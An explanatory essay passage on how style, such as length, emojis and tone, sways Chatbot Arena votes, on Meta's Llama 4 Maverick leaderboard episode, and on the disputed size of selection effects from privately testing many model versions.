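Style influences the votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that the ranking changed when they controlled for length and formatting. The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

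P(A beats B) = σ(quality gap + γ × style gap),

where γ is the estimated effect of a style feature, such as length. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, later added emojis and tone. Very positive answers won 64% of their contests with neutral ones, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Arena points. Cheerful models might also give better answers, so not all of that lead need come from the tone.

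In April 2025, Meta used Arena to promote its Llama 4 Maverick. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model the public could download. Arena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of its contests, and The Decoder (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Controlling for style, emojis and tone lowered the model's rank.

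Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included "Experimental". Arena changed its policy and added the public version.

### Choosing the best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had also tested 27 unreleased versions on the site before Llama 4 came out. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard. They argue that if a company tests many versions privately and publishes only the best score, that score will be inflated because it is partly due to luck.

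The size of this effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation of the effect of luck supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would, on average, score about two standard errors too high, or 12 to 13 points. New votes after release would gradually remove this advantage.

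But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes. If a company picks the version with the most cheerful answers, the next voters will probably like it too. Arena considers such selection legitimate and, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, called it positive if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences". That defence is fair where preference is the goal, as with the tone of a birthday message, but weaker for medical or programming answers, where a pleasant style can distract from an error.

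Singh and colleagues also tested how much Arena data helps a model by fine-tuning three copies of a 7B model on data mixes in which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. As the share rose, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard went from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU slipped from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena replies that an LLM judge, not people, decided the ArenaHard results. MMLU is also a narrow comparison, because nobody would expect chat training to improve multiple-choice answers much. The experiment shows that Arena data teaches skills or habits that ArenaHard rewards, but not whether users would benefit from them.

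### What votes can and can't detect

Votes have advantages over fixed benchmarks. People bring their own questions, which makes the test harder to memorise, although 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Voters can also notice a patronising tone or a misunderstood request, which many automatic tests miss.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, from September 2025, addresses part of the selection problem. It still lets companies test several unreleased versions, but marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. This reduces the effect of luck on scores, but not the effect of voters' tastes.

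Voters also work without the assistance that raters had, which makes it harder for a developer to learn from votes whether assisted labels produce a better policy. Suppose critics help raters remove a subtle bug from 10% of a policy's answers, and voters notice the bug in only one case out of five. If the two policies are otherwise evenly matched, the improvement affects 2% of the votes and raises the win rate from 50% to 51%. That is about 7 Arena points, less than the margin of error for each policy in the Berkeley experiment. Reviewers with more time, or with tests that reveal the bug, could detect the same improvement with far fewer comparisons.
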